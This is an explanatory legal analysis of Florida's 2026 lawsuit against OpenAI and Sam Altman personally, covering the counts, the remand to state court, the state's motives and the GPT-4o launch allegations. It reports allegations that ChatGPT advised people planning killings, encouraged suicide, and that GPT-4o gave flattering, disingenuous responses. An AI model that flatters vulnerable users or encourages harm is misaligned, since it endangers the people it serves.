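# Sam Altman as a personal defendant in Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT

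## The lawsuit and Altman's place in it

On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive and co-founder, Sam Altman. Attorney General James Uthmeier filed the case for the state in the Circuit Court for Highlands County, part of Florida's Tenth Judicial Circuit. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT gave advice to people planning killings, including the student who killed two people and injured six at Florida State University in 2025. It also alleges that the chatbot encouraged vulnerable users toward suicide, made teenagers dependent on it, weakened users' critical thinking and gave unreliable answers on medicine, tax and law, and that OpenAI collected young children's personal data without parental consent. Florida blames these harms on a rush to market and on safety assurances that it alleges the defendants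 knew were false.

"OpenAI" here means five legal entities, all formed under Delaware law. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit parent. OpenAI Group PBC, which sits beneath it, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The other three are subsidiaries: OpenAI OpCo, LLC, which runs ChatGPT and its subscriptions; OpenAI Global, LLC, the direct parent of OpCo; and OpenAI Holdings, LLC, which according to Florida owns the underlying technology. Altman, a California resident, is the sixth defendant and the only individual. The complaint mentions OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, several times and portrays him unflatteringly, but Florida did not sue him.

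The state is the plaintiff, and some victims and families have brought separate suits. The case is civil, so a judgment could cost the defendants money or restrict what they do, but could not send anyone to prison. Florida filed the case in Highlands County, where it alleges that ChatGPT has thousands of users, out of millions statewide. The complaint describes no specific incident there.

### The ten counts

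Florida's case has ten counts, or separate legal claims, each with its own elements to prove, so Altman could defeat some and lose on others. Four rest on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), the state's main consumer protection law. One of these four uses a standard from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that requires parental consent before an online service collects data from children under 13. The other six are based on common law, the rules judges have developed case by case, although the nuisance count also cites Florida statutes.

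| Count | Claim | Core of the allegation | Against Altman? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | FDUTPA: unfair and immoral practices | Offering a dangerous product without adequate warnings, age checks or safety testing | Yes |
| II | FDUTPA: unconscionable practices | Offering that product, to children among others, on take-it-or-leave-it terms | Yes |
| III | FDUTPA: deceptive practices | Misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, testing, abilities and human-like traits | Yes |
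| IV | FDUTPA: unfair practices, measured by COPPA | Collecting data from children under 13 without notice to parents or their consent | Yes |
| V | Negligence | Failing to take reasonable care in design, testing and warnings | Yes |
| VI | Gross negligence | Carelessness so serious that it shows conscious disregard for the safety of others | Yes |
| VII | Strict liability: design defect | Releasing a defectively designed product, a claim that needs no proof of carelessness | Yes |
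| VIII | Strict liability: failure to warn | Giving no adequate warning of the product's hazards | Yes |
| IX | Fraudulent misrepresentation | Telling consumers that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers | No, OpenAI only |
| X | Public nuisance | Unreasonably interfering with health and safety across Florida | Yes |

Florida does not explain in the complaint why it left Altman out of Count IX. One likely reason is that liability for fraud falls on whoever made the false statement, and the statements quoted in that count are the company's own, such as the claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default." The omission helps Altman less than the table might suggest, because Count III, which does name him, covers much of the same ground under the consumer law. Florida also bases its nuisance claim, Count X, on the conduct described in Counts I through IX, so the alleged fraud is still part of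 the case against him.

Nine counts are brought "Against All Defendants," but Altman's name appears in the text of only two of them. In Count VI, Florida alleges that he pushed out one model without enough safety review, and in Count VII that he knew of ChatGPT's capacity for harm. The other seven include him only as one of the "Defendants," a word that covers six parties with quite different roles. Any basis for holding him personally liable on those seven has to come from the 171 paragraphs of background that every count incorporates, including the general allegation that he personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release.

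### What the complaint is evidence of

A complaint contains one side's allegations, and no judge or jury has found any of them to be true. The defendants may answer them one by one, or they may first ask the court to dismiss the case. If they argue that the claims are legally insufficient, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. A lawsuit can therefore be well under way before anyone tests its facts.

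In paragraph 8, the state's lawyers plead the defendants' public statements on personal knowledge and all other matters "upon information and belief," a phrase for things that a party believes based on what others have reported. The distinction hardly matters for OpenAI's advertising, which anyone can look up, but it matters a good deal for Altman. The lawyers plead what he said in interviews and on stage on personal knowledge, but most of the case against him depends on what he did inside the company, which they plead on information and belief.

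The footnotes in Florida's complaint cite news articles, academic studies, OpenAI's web pages and complaints filed by other plaintiffs. They cite no internal document that the state obtained from OpenAI through its own investigation. For Altman's career, the Florida Attorney General relies heavily on one April 2026 *New Yorker* article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who interviewed more than a hundred people.

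A plaintiff may properly start a case with a magazine's report of what an unnamed employee said, but it could not expect to win a trial with one, because such a report is ordinarily hearsay. To prove the same fact to a jury, Florida would need the employee's testimony, the original email, or an admission from Altman. Lawyers gather such material in discovery, when each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

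### Why officers are not normally liable

The law treats a company as a person separate from the people who own and run it. The company signs the contracts, owns the property and owes the debts. If it cannot pay, its creditors ordinarily cannot collect the rest from its shareholders, who stand to lose only what they invested. This protection for owners is limited liability in the strict sense. Officers have a related protection because they act as the company's agents. For example, a chief executive who signs a lease on the company's behalf does not owe the rent.

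Wrongs that injure other people work a little differently. If a delivery firm's driver speeds and hits a pedestrian, the driver is liable because he did it, and the firm is liable because he was doing its work. The firm's chief executive, who was in another city and knew nothing about it, is not liable, even though everyone at the firm answers to him. But if he had ordered his drivers to skip their brake checks and the brakes had failed, he would have done something wrong himself, and the existence of the company would not excuse him.

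Florida portrays Altman as the executive who gave the order and seeks to hold him personally liable for what it calls "his reckless and willful conduct as founder and CEO," not merely for holding the job. It does not plead veil piercing, in which a court makes owners pay a company's debts because they misused the company as their instrument. The case against Altman therefore depends on what he personally did, decided or knew, however large OpenAI's own liability is.

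### From the investigation to federal court and back

The lawsuit grew out of an investigation that Uthmeier announced in a post on X on April 9, 2026. *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Fabbro, 2026) quoted him as demanding answers about activities that had "hurt kids, endangered Americans," and contributed to the Florida State University shooting. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reported that his office later widened the inquiry to possible criminal charges. The criminal inquiry is separate from the civil suit, and a result in one would not decide the other.

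Florida filed its complaint less than eight weeks after the announcement. Mealey's' *Florida Files Negligence, Strict Liability Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) noted that the complaint opens with a screenshot from ChatGPT's website containing the phrase "built with safety in mind." The state's entire first numbered paragraph is the reply "Not so." At a news conference the same day, Uthmeier accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). His office's press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, gave Altman and the company equal prominence. Among the remedies sought, Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) highlighted civil penalties and an order to stop collecting certain data from children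 under 13 without parental consent.

OpenAI's first reported move was to remove the case from state to federal court. A defendant can do this if the plaintiff could have filed the case in federal court. The two usual grounds are that the parties are citizens of different states or that the case arises under federal law. The first is generally unavailable when a state is the plaintiff, because a state is not a citizen of any state. OpenAI relied on the second, arguing that Florida had raised questions of federal law by invoking COPPA, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*. The case went to Judge Aileen Cannon, an appointee of President Trump who had earlier dismissed the classified documents prosecution against him.

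On July 10 Florida asked Cannon to remand the case, or send it back to state court. Its lawyers had drafted the complaint in anticipation of this dispute. One paragraph disclaims every federal claim, and Count IV states that Florida is not using its authority to enforce COPPA. Congress allowed state attorneys general to sue under COPPA in federal court, and OpenAI's argument would have been hard to resist if Florida had done so. Florida instead sued under its own consumer law, FDUTPA, which treats a breach of other laws against unfair or deceptive practices as a breach of FDUTPA itself. Count IV therefore uses COPPA as the standard for unfairness, but the right to sue comes from Florida law. The state added that COPPA was only one of several theories behind its consumer claims, which also concern warnings, testing, reliability and the way OpenAI described its product.

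In the motion, Florida called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of stalling, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows* (2026). WQCS reported that the state also asked for its costs and attorney's fees, arguing that OpenAI had no objectively reasonable basis for removal.

The federal court granted Florida's request to send the case back to state court. It held that state consumer protection claims do not give it jurisdiction just by resting on a violation of federal law, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), published on September 10. It also held that the case did not fall under "complete preemption", a rare doctrine that treats a state-law claim as federal from the start because Congress has so thoroughly taken over the subject. The ruling covered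 Altman as well as the company, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026), published four days later.

The remand was a limited win for the state, because the federal court decided only which court should hear the case, not whether Florida's claims are right. OpenAI and Altman can still argue in Highlands County, as a defense, that COPPA overrides a state claim built on COPPA's rules. The remand also changed little of the law that governs Altman. A federal judge would have applied the same Florida rules of liability to the nine counts against him, and would have started from the same Florida statute in deciding whether the court had jurisdiction over a Californian. State judges will now apply those rules, and any appeal will go through the state's courts. Federal law generally bars an appeal from a remand for lack of jurisdiction, so the case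 is unlikely to return to federal court on the same argument.

### Where the case stands, and OpenAI's response

Back in state court, Florida quickly asked for a temporary injunction on September 28, seeking an order that would bind both OpenAI and Altman while the case is pending. According to Walker and Lotz (2026) in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, the state argued that the company cannot properly regulate its own technology.

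That motion is the last event in Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), an online tracker that listed the case, number 26000295GCAXMX, as "under deliberation" in mid-November. No ruling on the motion has come to light in press coverage since October, nor has a motion by Altman to dismiss the claims against him, an amended complaint, an appeal or a trial date. The lack of coverage is fairly good evidence that no judge has ruled, since an order halting or refusing to halt work at OpenAI would have been front-page news. It is weaker evidence that there have been no routine filings, which reporters often pass over. On the public record, the case is still pending in Highlands County at an early stage as of early December 2026, and Altman is still a defendant.

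OpenAI's reported response in this case has dealt more with where the case should be heard than with the facts. Its position on similar facts is clearer from three private suits over the Florida State University shooting, which it has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss. In those suits, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one.

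If the Highlands County court accepted the second argument, Counts VII and VIII would fail against every defendant, including Altman, because this kind of strict liability applies only to products. The argument about criminal use is relevant to the negligence counts, at least where the harm was a shooting. Neither argument does much to weaken the consumer protection counts, which mainly challenge what the defendants told the public and how they treated children's data.

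In April 2025, before Florida sued, OpenAI published an explanation of why GPT-4o, a model it had released in ChatGPT in May 2024, had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous." Florida quotes the passage as an admission. OpenAI could also present it as evidence that the company found a fault and corrected it publicly. The statement is the company's, and it doesn't establish what Altman himself knew when OpenAI released the model.

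## Why Florida sued the chief executive as well as the company

Florida could have sued only the five OpenAI entities, which own and run ChatGPT and collect the revenue. An order against them would be enough to change the product. Adding Altman makes the case harder to bring, and the state has only partly explained why it named him.

### The reasons the state gave

In paragraph 6 of its complaint, the state says it wants OpenAI to obey consumer law and end conduct it considers dangerous. In paragraph 7, it separately seeks to hold Altman liable for his own behavior, including what the state calls his "utter disregard for the risk to human life." The state is suing him because it blames him personally. It does not suggest in that paragraph that OpenAI might be unable to pay, or that an order against the company would fail without him.

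Uthmeier made much the same case aloud on June 1. He said "Sam Altman and ChatGPT" had "chosen the AI race over the safety and security of our kids" (Wood, *Florida announces lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). He also promised to "make them pay for hurting our kids" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Florida lawsuit accuses OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman of endangering children*, 2026). In these remarks, he treated Altman and the company as one opponent and didn't explain why suing the company alone would have been inadequate.

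In his office's press release, Florida Attorney General Uthmeier accused "OpenAI and Altman" of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company. That accusation is a partial explanation for suing Altman as well as OpenAI. If the warnings reached Altman and he had the power to act on them, then suing him follows from the state's account of what went wrong.

OpenAI's reply that day did not address the claim against Altman. In the statement quoted in NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*, a spokesperson expressed sympathy for parents who had lost children and listed the company's protections for minors, including a tool that predicts users' ages and a more protective default for anyone whose age is uncertain.

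### Money and a finding of fault

Uthmeier's promise to "make them pay" suggests that Florida wants a second source of payment, though Altman would be a small one compared with OpenAI. The company was valued at $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Small (2026), in *Florida Is Suing Sam Altman and OpenAI Over Public Safety Risks*. Forbes has put Altman's fortune in the low billions, which is well under one percent of that valuation. Most of his fortune comes from investments in other companies, and he received no shares when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

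Altman's money could matter if OpenAI collapsed before paying a judgment, since the company's valuation is not cash. Otherwise, the state would look to the company first. Uthmeier told reporters that Altman and OpenAI could owe "potentially up to billions of dollars" in penalties, NPR reported, but state officials applied the figure to the company in Fox Business' *Florida AG says OpenAI 'exposed' to billions in potential damages*. If OpenAI also covered Altman's share through indemnification, in which a company pays its officer's legal costs and liabilities, Florida would be collecting both shares from OpenAI.

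A finding that Altman was personally at fault is probably worth more to the state than a finding against OpenAI alone. A jury can decide that OpenAI was negligent without identifying who among its thousands of employees made the bad decision. Only a claim against Altman can produce a judgment that he did something wrong. That judgment, and any order attached to it, would also still apply to him if he moved to another company. Such a move is a real possibility, since OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023 before taking him back within days.

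Another argument for suing Altman personally is deterrence. An executive who expects the company to pay may treat penalties as a cost of doing business, and a judgment in his own name is harder to dismiss that way. But the threat could backfire, because an executive whose liability depends on what he knew has a reason to stay out of safety reviews and ask for fewer memos.

### Altman's testimony and the apex rule

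Much of the case against Altman concerns decisions made inside OpenAI, so Florida will want to question him under oath before trial, in a deposition. A plaintiff can seek a chief executive's deposition without suing him, but Florida law gives senior officers a way to resist, known as the apex doctrine. Florida's courts first applied the doctrine to government officials. In 2021 the state's Supreme Court extended it to corporate officers and wrote it into Rule 1.280 of the Florida Rules of Civil Procedure.

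The officer, or the company on his behalf, can ask the judge to block the deposition, but must include his sworn statement explaining that he lacks "unique, personal knowledge of the issues being litigated." They must also show that he is senior enough to qualify, which would be easy for Altman. The judge must then block the deposition unless the party seeking it proves that it has exhausted other discovery, that what it obtained is inadequate, and that the officer has unique, personal knowledge. The judge can reconsider if more evidence emerges.

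The rule contains no exception for an officer who is also a defendant, so it still applies to Altman. But naming him as a defendant makes the sworn statement much harder to write. The head of a car company can usually swear that he has no special knowledge of a faulty brake. Altman would have to swear the same about his own alleged decisions, including one to push out GPT-4o without enough safety review. He could say that he never made such a decision, which would also be a defense to the claim. But he would be saying so under oath before knowing what the state might find, and one contradictory email could undermine both the sworn statement and the defense.

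The GPT-4o allegation would have given Florida a decent argument for deposing Altman even if it had not sued him, though the state would probably have had to question OpenAI's safety staff first. Naming him as a defendant therefore mostly gives the state speed and leverage.

Making Altman a defendant gives Florida some smaller advantages. The state can require him to answer written questions under oath and to admit or deny particular facts, which it could not require of a mere witness. It can also use his past statements against him personally, though many were already usable against OpenAI because he speaks for the company. Suing him does not ensure that he will travel to Highlands County for questioning, since Florida courts ordinarily let out-of-state defendants give depositions near home.

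The Florida Attorney General's complaint also cites press coverage of the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where Altman testified in May 2026. A former OpenAI director testified in the same proceeding about a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman.

### Pressure to settle, publicity and the election

A personal claim can make a company more willing to settle. It takes up the chief executive's time, gives the other side access to his messages and may create a conflict between his interests and the company's. Altman's best defense on some counts could be that other people at OpenAI made the decisions, but OpenAI would not want him to argue that. If their positions differed enough, they would need separate lawyers. The timing adds to the pressure because a company preparing to sell shares must tell investors about its material lawsuits, and a claim that its chief executive disregarded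 human life would be embarrassing to disclose.

A weak claim against an executive gives a company little reason to pay, especially if its lawyers expect a judge to dismiss it within months. Florida also hasn't appeared in public to be seeking a quick deal. *OpenAI Sued by Florida Over Claims Company Put Profit Over Safety* (McLaughlin, 2026) quotes Uthmeier telling OpenAI to "get ready for a fight." His office asked for a temporary injunction soon after the case returned to state court.

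The publicity gained by suing Altman is easier to see. The Philadelphia Inquirer, NPR, Wood and Small all put his name in their headlines, and Small's put it ahead of OpenAI's. The state seems to have written the complaint for people who read such coverage. Of its 171 paragraphs of background, 31 fall under the heading "Sam Altman's Dangerous and Deceptive Management of OpenAI," and some cover companies he ran or worked for before ChatGPT existed. Those paragraphs describe the sort of man the state thinks he is, but they do little to prove any of the nine counts, because courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a person's past behavior to show that he acted the same way again.

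The attention was clearly useful to Uthmeier, who was due to face voters for the first time in November 2026. Governor Ron DeSantis had appointed Uthmeier, his former chief of staff, as attorney general in February 2025. Uthmeier announced the investigation in April, sued in June and requested the injunction five weeks before election day. Critics could argue from this timing that the suit is political. McLaughlin quoted Uthmeier calling it "a monumental generational lawsuit to bring about needed change to protect our kids."

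The timing doesn't establish an electoral motive, since it also fits the more ordinary explanation that Uthmeier acted as material became available. Prosecutors had reviewed the Florida State University gunman's chat logs by April, and the *New Yorker* article on which the state relies for Altman's history appeared on April 6, three days before Uthmeier announced his investigation. Most American states elect their attorneys general, so critics of a prominent state lawsuit can nearly always allege an electoral motive. Such a motive would not help Altman much in court, because a judge deciding whether the allegations amount to a valid claim does not consider whether the plaintiff also wanted votes.

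### A common motive that does not fit

Plaintiffs sometimes sue an individual to keep a case out of federal court. Suppose a Florida shopper slips in a national chain's store. If she sues only the chain, it can usually move the case to federal court under what is called diversity jurisdiction, because she and the chain are citizens of different states, when enough money is at stake. If she also brings a genuine claim against the store's manager, a fellow Floridian, the chain can't move the case on that basis.

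Suing Altman could not have helped Florida defeat diversity jurisdiction, which was already unavailable because the plaintiff is a state. Even if the plaintiff were an ordinary Floridian, Altman's presence would not block removal to federal court, because he is a Californian.

OpenAI's corporate structure can be a bigger obstacle to federal jurisdiction than naming its chief executive as a defendant. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, explained that a limited liability company takes the citizenship of each of its members, and of those members' members. In an earlier defamation suit by Walters, a Georgia man, OpenAI could not show diversity of citizenship because it would not disclose all its indirect members. Three of the five companies that Florida sued are limited liability companies.

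Florida tried to stay in its own courts by relying only on state law. It had recently sued Meta directly under COPPA and failed to keep that case in Florida. The judge ruled that COPPA generally requires a state to sue where the defendant is located, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf*. She rejected the state's argument that a Meta subsidiary incorporated in Florida was enough to keep the case there, and said that Florida would have to refile somewhere appropriate, such as northern California. A direct COPPA claim against OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco, would have risked the same result.

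### What naming him costs

The first drawback of suing Altman is an early fight over whether a Florida court has jurisdiction over a Californian who runs a California-based company. OpenAI does business with millions of Floridians, but Altman's links to the state are much weaker. New Mexico lost Mark Zuckerberg as a defendant at this stage of its suit against Meta. Florida's appellate rules allow the losing side to appeal immediately from a ruling on jurisdiction over a defendant, so the dispute could last many months before a court considers the facts of the case.

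Suing Altman also means the state has to plead facts about him in particular, whereas its case against OpenAI can rely on the combined acts of the company's employees. Seven counts include him only as one of the "Defendants." Those counts are easy to attack in a motion to dismiss, and his lawyers can fairly ask which acts in each are supposed to be his.

Dismissal of the claim against Altman would embarrass the state but perhaps do it little practical harm. Florida judges usually give a plaintiff at least one chance to repair a deficient complaint, and discovery in the continuing case against OpenAI might by then have supplied the missing facts. Under the state's consumer law, a defendant who defeats the attorney general can recover legal fees only if the suit raised no arguable issue or the state acted in bad faith. Preparing the claim also took little work, since the state drew largely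 on published reports. The larger risk is to the state's narrative, because OpenAI could present the ruling as a victory over the most publicized part of the case, even if the court dismissed Altman only because of where he lives.

### Private plaintiffs who had already named Altman

Florida was the first state to sue Altman over ChatGPT, but families had already been suing him for nine months. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. They alleged that Altman had brought forward the release of GPT-4o to beat Google and had "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time for testing. The Florida Attorney General makes the same allegation in almost the same words, relying on a theory of Altman's personal fault that private lawyers had already developed.

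Seven more suits followed in California's state courts on November 6, 2025, all against OpenAI and Altman. Four concerned suicides, and the other three were brought by people who said ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions or other psychological harm. Florida's complaint retells the stories of Joshua Enneking, Zane Shamblin and Allan Brooks from these suits. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, also sued Altman, again alleging that he had overridden safety objections.

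Two suits in federal court in Tallahassee also name Altman as a defendant. Mall (2026) and Askins (2026), both titled *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, open with Uthmeier's remark that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder." Law360 reported that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss three Florida State University suits, and these appear to be two of them. The plaintiffs chose federal court, so they can't have added Altman to avoid it.

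By June 2026, people had filed more than 20 suits against OpenAI over harms they attributed to ChatGPT, according to NPR. Altman has repeatedly been named as a defendant, but no reported ruling appears to have decided whether he can be held personally liable. In the Raine case, OpenAI has denied causing Adam's death and argued that he misused the product. Florida could therefore model its complaint on many earlier ones, but it had no judgment to rely on.

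The nearest comparison from another chatbot company is a lawsuit against Character.AI and its two founders. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, filed it in 2024 after her son's suicide. The company settled the case, along with others, in January 2026, so no jury decided what the founders themselves had done.

### The Sacklers and Juul's founders

State attorneys general have sued company owners and executives before, notably over opioid painkillers. In June 2018 Massachusetts sued Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, along with members of the Sackler family, who owned it, and other directors and executives. The state alleged that they had personally directed a deceptive sales campaign, down to the number of sales representatives visiting doctors. The individuals argued that Massachusetts courts had no jurisdiction over them. In 2019 a judge let the case proceed because the state had alleged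 that they were personally involved in sales aimed at Massachusetts.

Purdue had by then filed for bankruptcy, and the money came through a settlement. The Supreme Court rejected a first version in 2024 because it would have blocked claims against the Sacklers by people who had not agreed to give them up. A bankruptcy judge approved a replacement in November 2025, which requires the family to pay about $6.5 billion over 15 years. The Sacklers have denied wrongdoing, and no jury found any of them liable.

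The 2019 ruling is encouraging for Florida because it shows that detailed allegations about an individual's decisions can keep an out-of-state defendant in the case. The financial reason for suing the Sacklers is less relevant to Altman. They had taken more than $10 billion out of Purdue before it went bankrupt, so states that wanted full payment had to pursue the family. Altman has taken no comparable sum out of OpenAI, and the company is still there to pay.

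Juul, the e-cigarette maker, is a closer match because the individuals were founders accused of putting growth ahead of teenagers' safety. North Carolina sued the company in 2019 and settled for $40 million in 2021. Later that year, it sued the founders, James Monsees and Adam Bowen. Juul had already agreed to pay the state and change how it sold its products, which suggests that holding the founders personally accountable was a large part of the second suit's purpose. In federal litigation by users, school districts and local governments, a judge allowed many of the claims against the founders to proceed. Juul then settled thousands of those cases in December 2022, and the settlements also covered its officers and directors.

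Maura Healey of Massachusetts and Josh Stein of North Carolina, the attorneys general who brought these cases, both later became governors. Their careers support the suspicion that such suits help attorneys general politically, but the suits also survived serious challenges in court or brought in substantial sums.

States do not yet have a settled practice on whether to sue AI executives along with their companies. A month before Florida sued, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly posed as doctors, and NPR described that suit as against the company alone. Pennsylvania had less reason to name an executive, because a chatbot that claims to be a doctor may break the state's medical licensing rules no matter who approved it, whereas Florida's account of GPT-4o depends on someone having chosen to release it too soon.

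## What the complaint says Altman himself did

Florida alleges that Altman himself chose to release GPT-4o too soon. This is the most important accusation the complaint makes against him by name, but the complaint gives no source for it. The Florida Attorney General also makes a variety of lesser accusations, including that Altman broke a promise about computing power and that staff revolted at a company he sold in 2012. Sworn testimony from former colleagues supports some of these.

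In the part of the complaint about Altman's management, 21 of the 32 footnotes cite the April 2026 *New Yorker* article. Its reporters discussed the 16,000-word article in an interview with the legal site *Lawfare* that also covered possible fraud and national security (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). Florida says the people they interviewed for the article have firsthand knowledge. Many probably do, but readers can't tell whether an anonymous source heard Altman speak or heard about it later.

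### General control over ChatGPT

In paragraph 15, Florida alleges that Altman "has personally directed the design, development, safety policies, and deployment of ChatGPT." It adds in paragraph 28 that he "generally controlled, directed, approved, and ratified" the harmful conduct, and in paragraph 42 that he personally chose which features went into production. Proof of that last claim could connect him to particular features that the state blames for harm, such as the memory function that OpenAI turned on by default. But the state gives no example of a feature Altman approved and cites no source for any of the three paragraphs.

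A sentence nearly identical to paragraph 15 appears in two earlier complaints, Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), filed for Adam Raine's parents, and Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025), filed for a user named Jacob Irwin. Florida's lawyers added the words "personally" and "as used in Florida." Lawyers often borrow from each other's complaints, and doing so is not improper, but the borrowing suggests that the sentence is a lawyer's description of what chief executives do rather than something a witness told the state.

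Altman could hardly deny that he had the authority to stop a release. It is less clear how often he used it, because journalists who looked into particular safety decisions at OpenAI found that other executives were involved. Launch approvals, product meeting notes and his own messages would show which decisions reached him.

### The GPT-4o launch and its week of testing

According to paragraph 163, the defendants learned in early 2024 that Google was about to release an updated model, and they moved GPT-4o's launch to the day before that release. In paragraph 164, Florida alleges that OpenAI then spent one week on testing that required months. The state first names Altman in paragraph 165, where it alleges that safety staff demanded more time and he "personally overruled them." It repeats the accusation in the gross negligence count, saying in paragraph 254 that he "personally pushed the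 rollout."

Florida's complaint does not specify which defendant chose the launch date. In the Raine complaint, Edelson PC alleged that Altman himself learned of Google's plan and moved the launch to May 13, 2024. Florida makes the same allegation but replaces "Altman" with "Defendants." Its lawyers may have made the change for style, or because they had no source for his part in the decision. The state specifically accuses Altman of refusing to delay the launch, but not of bringing it forward.

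The single week of testing has much better support. *The Washington Post* reported it in July 2024, in an article that the Sun Journal republished. Three anonymous people told the newspaper that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol to meet a launch date "set by OpenAI's leaders." The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. A representative of the preparedness team, which evaluates models for catastrophic risks, was also anonymous but was describing his own team's work. He confirmed that the tests took one week and called the timing "squeezed."

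Florida quotes his criticism but omits his defense of the testing. He told the *Post* that a week was enough to complete the tests. He had also anticipated the problem. In April, he and company leaders, including then chief technology officer Mira Murati, agreed that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which his team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. His team held practice runs and arranged for evaluators in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A company spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process," but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. She said the company had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

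Altman's lawyers could also point to places where Florida departs from the Sun Journal article. The *Post* did not report that the tests required months. Florida puts "dismayed" and "vaunted new preparedness protocol" in quotation marks as if employees had used those words, but they are the reporters' own. Florida also omits the reporters' observation that employees expected the model to pass. In paragraph 167, it quotes William Saunders, a former researcher, on safety work done "in service of meeting the shipping date." Saunders resigned in February 2024, about three months before GPT-4o came out, so he is unlikely to have seen its final tests.

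Florida goes further in a footnote to paragraph 166, asserting that the rushed review caused Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to leave OpenAI. Sutskever was a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Leike ran a safety team with him. Florida cites no source, and the claim is hard to believe of Sutskever because he had not returned to work since a fight over Altman's leadership six months earlier, according to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*.

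A more important weakness is that the preparedness team spent the week of testing looking for dangers on the scale of many deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, not checking how GPT-4o would answer a depressed teenager after months of conversation. More time for the same tests might have revealed nothing about the behavior that Florida blames for suicides.

Edelson PC makes a stronger argument on this point, which Florida did not adopt. OpenAI's document about its later model GPT-5 reports that, on requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% when testers asked a single question and 73.5% when they carried on a conversation. The law firm infers that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions before launch. If it is right, OpenAI used the wrong kind of test, and more time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to change the method.

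### Whether Altman "personally overruled" safety staff

Florida cites no source for the sentence in paragraph 165 alleging that Altman overruled his staff. The paragraph's only footnote supports the sentences that follow, in which an "employee" complains that the company planned its launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch." The state took that quotation from Futurism, which had taken it from the *Post*. Both publications identified the speaker only as an anonymous person familiar with the matter, not as an employee. The *Post* also did not report that Altman had overruled anyone.

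The earlier version in the Raine lawsuit has no better support. In paragraph 94 of that complaint, Edelson PC specified that the staff had wanted more time for "red teaming," in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The law firm cited no source and pleaded the claim on information and belief. It kept the unsourced sentence in the *First Amended Complaint*. In its analysis of the Raine suit, Tech Policy Press traced the party quotation to the *Post* but attributed the overruling only to the suit.

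Other plaintiffs have since repeated the claim, but this adds no evidence if all their complaints depend on the same unnamed source. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), on behalf of a mother whose daughter died by suicide, gets the order of events wrong. It alleges that Altman promised to do more about safety after Leike criticized the company, then broke that promise by rushing out GPT-4o. Leike published his criticism on May 17, 2024, four days after the launch.

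The claim may still be true. A plaintiff does not have to reveal its evidence in a complaint, and lawyers sometimes hear from former employees who want to stay anonymous. The Raine family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that he expected to prove to a jury that the rushed release had greatly increased OpenAI's value and caused Adam's death. The *Post* reported that employees complained and the launch went ahead, so somebody presumably rejected or ignored their complaints. Altman is an obvious candidate, and so is Murati, since the preparedness representative had agreed on the backup plan with her and other leaders.

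Altman has formally denied the accusation without giving his side of the story. Particle News reported that he and OpenAI entered a general denial in the Raine case, which under California procedure disputes every allegation and need not explain any of them. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, the family's lawyer complained that the company had not addressed the rushed launch. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) does not address the launch either, though it discusses Adam's circumstances and the need to read his chats in full. These sources do not show whether anyone asked Altman for more time or what he answered.

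### The promise of computing power for safety research

Florida also accuses Altman of failing to support the superalignment team, which Sutskever and Leike ran. The team was meant to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In paragraphs 139 to 143, the Florida Attorney General alleges that Altman promised the team 20% of OpenAI's computing power in 2022, that it received 1% to 2%, mostly on the company's worst chips, and that OpenAI later dissolved it. The state relies mainly on the *New Yorker*.

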